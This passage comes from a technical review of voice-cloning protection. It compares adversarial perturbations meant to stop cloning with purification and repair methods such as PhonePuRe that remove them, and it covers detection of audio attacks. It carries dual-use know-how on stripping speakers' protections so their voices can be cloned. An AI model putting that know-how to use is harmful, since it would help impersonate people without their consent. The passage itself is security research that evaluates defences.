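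| VoiceGuard | 3.6 / 3.9 | 26.2 / 12.5 | 65.6 / 71.2 | 72.3 / 83.0 |

AudioPure raised the average acceptance rate from about 10% to 60% with one verification model and 65% with the other. It removed most of the protection AttackVC and VoiceGuard provided, but much less of AntiFake's.

AntiFake may resist removal better because it optimises against four speaker encoders at once, so its effect depends less on the details of any one. But the team also used AntiFake's default settings, while adjusting AttackVC and VoiceGuard for each cloning model until fewer than 20% of clones passed verification. This may have left those two methods with little margin. The team couldn't get either of them to work against SeedVC, which uses features of the recording other than the speaker embedding, so the averages for AttackVC and VoiceGuard cover only five cloning models.

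Purification sometimes made the clones worse. DualPure, another purifier for speech commands, lowered the acceptance rate for clones made from AntiFake-protected speech from 15.2% to 3.7%. Recognising a command requires only the word, so a purifier designed for commands can lose the fine detail that distinguishes one voice from another, which cloning requires.

### Repairing the damage from purification

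Fan and colleagues compared speaker embeddings before and after ordinary purification. They found that the embeddings of different speakers moved closer together, and that each purified recording's embedding moved away from that of its clean original. The purified speech also sounded muffled. Some clones therefore failed because the purifier had damaged the speech, even when it had removed the perturbation.

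PhonePuRe adds a second stage to repair that damage. Write P for the purifier and R for the repair network. The team trained R on pairs of clean recordings x and their purified versions P(x), so that

R(P(x)) ≈ x

If purification makes protected and unprotected speech nearly the same, then P(x + δ) ≈ P(x), and therefore

R(P(x + δ)) ≈ x

The cloner can train the repair network without protected speech or any knowledge of the protection method. The network learns only to repair the damage the purifier typically causes, and the cloner can produce any number of training examples by running public recordings through the purifier.

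The network also receives a rough outline of the spoken words, built from the average spectrum of each phoneme (a basic speech sound of a language). This outline stays reliable because voice protection changes who seems to be speaking but leaves the words intact. The cloner needs a transcript of the recording to build the outline.

With both stages, the average acceptance rates were 71% and 82%. Leaving out the phonemes lowered them by only two or three points, leaving out the repair stage lowered them to 60% and 65%, and leaving out the initial purification lowered them to 35% and 37%. The biggest gain was on AntiFake, where ordinary purification had left the most distortion.

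The clones also sounded slightly better, with an average predicted MOS of 3.36, compared with 3.14 after AudioPure and 3.42 for clones of untouched speech. In a listening test, 20 people judged clones made from PhonePuRe's output to be the original speaker more often than clones made from existing purifiers' output.

These results may somewhat overstate how well a cloner would do. The team trained both stages on LibriSpeech and tested them on other speakers from the same collection of clean, read speech. A phone recording made in a noisy street would differ more from the training data. The protections also predate PhonePuRe, and none of them was designed with purification in mind.

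### Removers that know the perturbation method

A cloner who can run the protection software can also use it to protect thousands of recordings, then train a network to turn each protected version back into its original. Any public protection tool gives cloners this opportunity.

*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, by Chen and colleagues, compares removers with and without such training. It measures speaker verification, not cloning, and reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the verifier accepts strangers as often as it rejects the true speaker. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing, so a high rate means the voice is well hidden.

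The table gives results for male speakers, with a perturbation optimised separately for each recording. The SNR compares each recording with the original after correcting for volume, so a higher value means a closer match. The known verifier is the model used to compute the perturbation.

| Recording | SNR | Error rate, known verifier | Error rate, other verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1.2% | 1.2% |
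| Perturbed | 31.2 dB | 56.7% | 18.0% |
| After a median filter | 15.4 dB | 38.7% | 13.4% |
| After AAC compression | – | 21.6% | 8.4% |
| After quantisation | 26.7 dB | 18.5% | 9.1% |
| After neural resynthesis | – | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| After added noise | 23.9 dB | 13.0% | 5.9% |
| After a denoiser trained on ordinary noise | 31.3 dB | 56.6% | 18.1% |
| After a denoiser trained on these perturbations | 35.1 dB | 30.7% | 5.5% |

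The denoiser trained on ordinary noise had almost no effect. The same type of network helped considerably after training on perturbed speech, and it was the only method in the table that brought the recording clearly closer to the original. But adding faint random noise, which requires no knowledge of the perturbation, worked far better against the known verifier and nearly as well against the other. However, it moved the waveform further from the original.

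Restoring the recording and defeating the perturbation are thus separate goals. A cloner only needs to defeat the perturbation, as long as the processing doesn't spoil the voice. The results from *De-AntiFake* suggest that preserving the voice matters more for cloning than for verification.

Perturbations generated by a neural network are easier to remove than individually optimised ones. Such a network produces a perturbation for a recording in a single pass, which makes it attractive for live use. In the removability study, one of these networks raised the error rate for male speakers from 1.2% to 24.0%. A remover trained afterwards on its output brought the rate down to 1.5%, even though about half of the perturbation's power remained in the recording. Removal is probably easier because a fixed network tends to produce similar patterns for similar speech, which another network can learn.

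In the study's most striking result, a remover brought the SNR to 50.3 dB and the known verifier's error rates back to their original values. However, the team had trained the remover together with the perturbation network, using a shared loss that rewarded successful removal, so the perturbations were designed to be removable. This design would suit a speaker who wants a trusted person to be able to undo the protection, but we can infer little from the result about what an outside cloner could do.

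### Detecting attacks by comparing transcripts

The operator of a speech recogniser can use the same kinds of processing against attacks. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same text both times. A perturbation is usually fragile, so the transcript of an attack tends to change. WaveGuard flags the recording if the two transcripts differ by more than a set threshold.

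Detection is easier than removal because the operator can reject a suspicious recording without recovering its true words. A cloner gains much less from detection, since knowing that a recording is protected doesn't let them copy the voice.

Hussain and colleagues tried quantisation, resampling, filtering, mel inversion and linear predictive coding (LPC). LPC describes speech as a simple sound source passed through a filter that imitates the vocal tract, and rebuilds the speech from the filter's settings. Detection was 95% to 100% accurate against attacks designed to produce a chosen phrase but not to evade the defence.

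Those attacks included perturbations that Qin and colleagues' method had optimised over simulated rooms. These withstood the five transformations better than perturbations made without the simulated rooms, but despite their robustness to echo, their transcripts still changed enough for the attacks to be detected.

The team then designed adaptive attacks, which had to produce the target phrase both before and after the transformation. The table gives the perturbation level at which detection became no better than guessing. The samples are 16-bit, and the last column compares the perturbation's peak with that of the speech.

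| Defence | Perturbation's largest sample | Relative peak level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45.3 dB |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB |
| Quantisation | 215 | −36.7 dB |
| Resampling | 342 | −32.7 dB |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | −15.1 dB |

Filtering barely made the attack harder. The attacker needed about 27 times the perturbation amplitude against LPC, and about 30 times against mel inversion, as without a defence. Both keep only a coarse description of the speech, so the perturbation has to change that description and not just the details they discard.

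Hussain and colleagues conclude that an attacker can bypass these two defences only with clearly audible noise. But their adaptive attack limited the size of the perturbation at each sample and didn't hide it under louder parts of the speech. Ettenhofer and colleagues' listening test found that masking can make a much louder perturbation less noticeable, so an attack that uses masking might bypass the same defences with less audible noise. Hussain and colleagues also ran their tests on DeepSpeech, and results could differ on a current recogniser.

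Later work on speaker recognition supports part of the result. In 2022, Chen and colleagues (not the team behind the removability study) tested 22 transformations and found that most stopped working once the attacker accounted for them. Some speech codecs still worked, including Speex and AMR, which also rely on linear prediction. The most robust defence grouped similar frames of speech features, replaced each group with its average and retrained the model on perturbed speech. Compared with retraining alone, it raised accuracy by 13.6 percentage points and made attacks take about a hundred times as much effort. The study didn't test mel inversion or the comparison of transcripts, so it doesn't directly test WaveGuard.

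### Whether augmentation can cover purification

A speaker can include a known purifier among the random transformations used in EOT. Fan and colleagues tested this with AttackVC as the protection, DiffVC as the cloning model, and full access to the purifier, PhonePuRe. A verification model accepted 93.5% of the clones made after purification without this adaptation, and more than 80% with it. Averaging over 15 random draws per step instead of one made little difference.

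The experiment may underestimate what a speaker could achieve. A diffusion purifier runs its network many times, which makes exact gradients hard to compute, so the team used a straight-through estimator that treats the whole purifier as the identity. This is a poor approximation because the purifier regenerates the speech. The same estimator failed against mel inversion and LPC in the WaveGuard tests, where more accurate gradients eventually led to working attacks. The team computed better gradients for PhonePuRe's first stage, but not for its repair stage.

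The search also ran for only 150 steps, whereas a strong EOT search needed more than 1,000 in Sitawarin and colleagues' experiments on images. A better search might find a perturbation that survives PhonePuRe, though it would probably be louder.

Even then, the perturbation would be optimised for one known purifier, and a cloner could retrain that purifier, change its settings or use a different one. The speaker could average over several purifiers, which should help against similar ones, but robustness has often failed to carry over to unfamiliar transformations. FreeTalk's augmentations are much less like purification. Its added noise resembles the first half of diffusion purification, but nothing in its optimisation resembles the network that then rebuilds the speech.

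If listeners still recognise the speaker, the recording still contains the information that identifies the voice. Inaudible protection works only because speaker encoders respond to details that people ignore. A purifier that kept what people hear and replaced the rest would remove it. Only an audible change, such as the background noise in *SceneGuard*, could withstand such a purifier. No existing purifier is that good. Even PhonePuRe left 18% to 29% of the clones unable to pass verification, but nothing obvious prevents purifiers from getting closer.

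The best argument for augmentation is that it makes cloning more work. Many voice-cloning services need only an uploaded clip, and someone who clones voices in bulk may move on when a clip gives a poor result. A robust perturbation survives quick attempts to remove it, such as compressing or filtering the file. To remove a louder perturbation, a diffusion purifier must add more noise, which also removes more of the voice. If a recording is valuable to a cloner only for a short time, delaying them may be enough.

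Later cloners may not face that extra work, because the developers of a purifier do most of it. Training PhonePuRe required expertise and a large collection of speech, but only once, and Fan and colleagues have published the code. A later cloner can start from their work and apply it to recordings that speakers protected years earlier.
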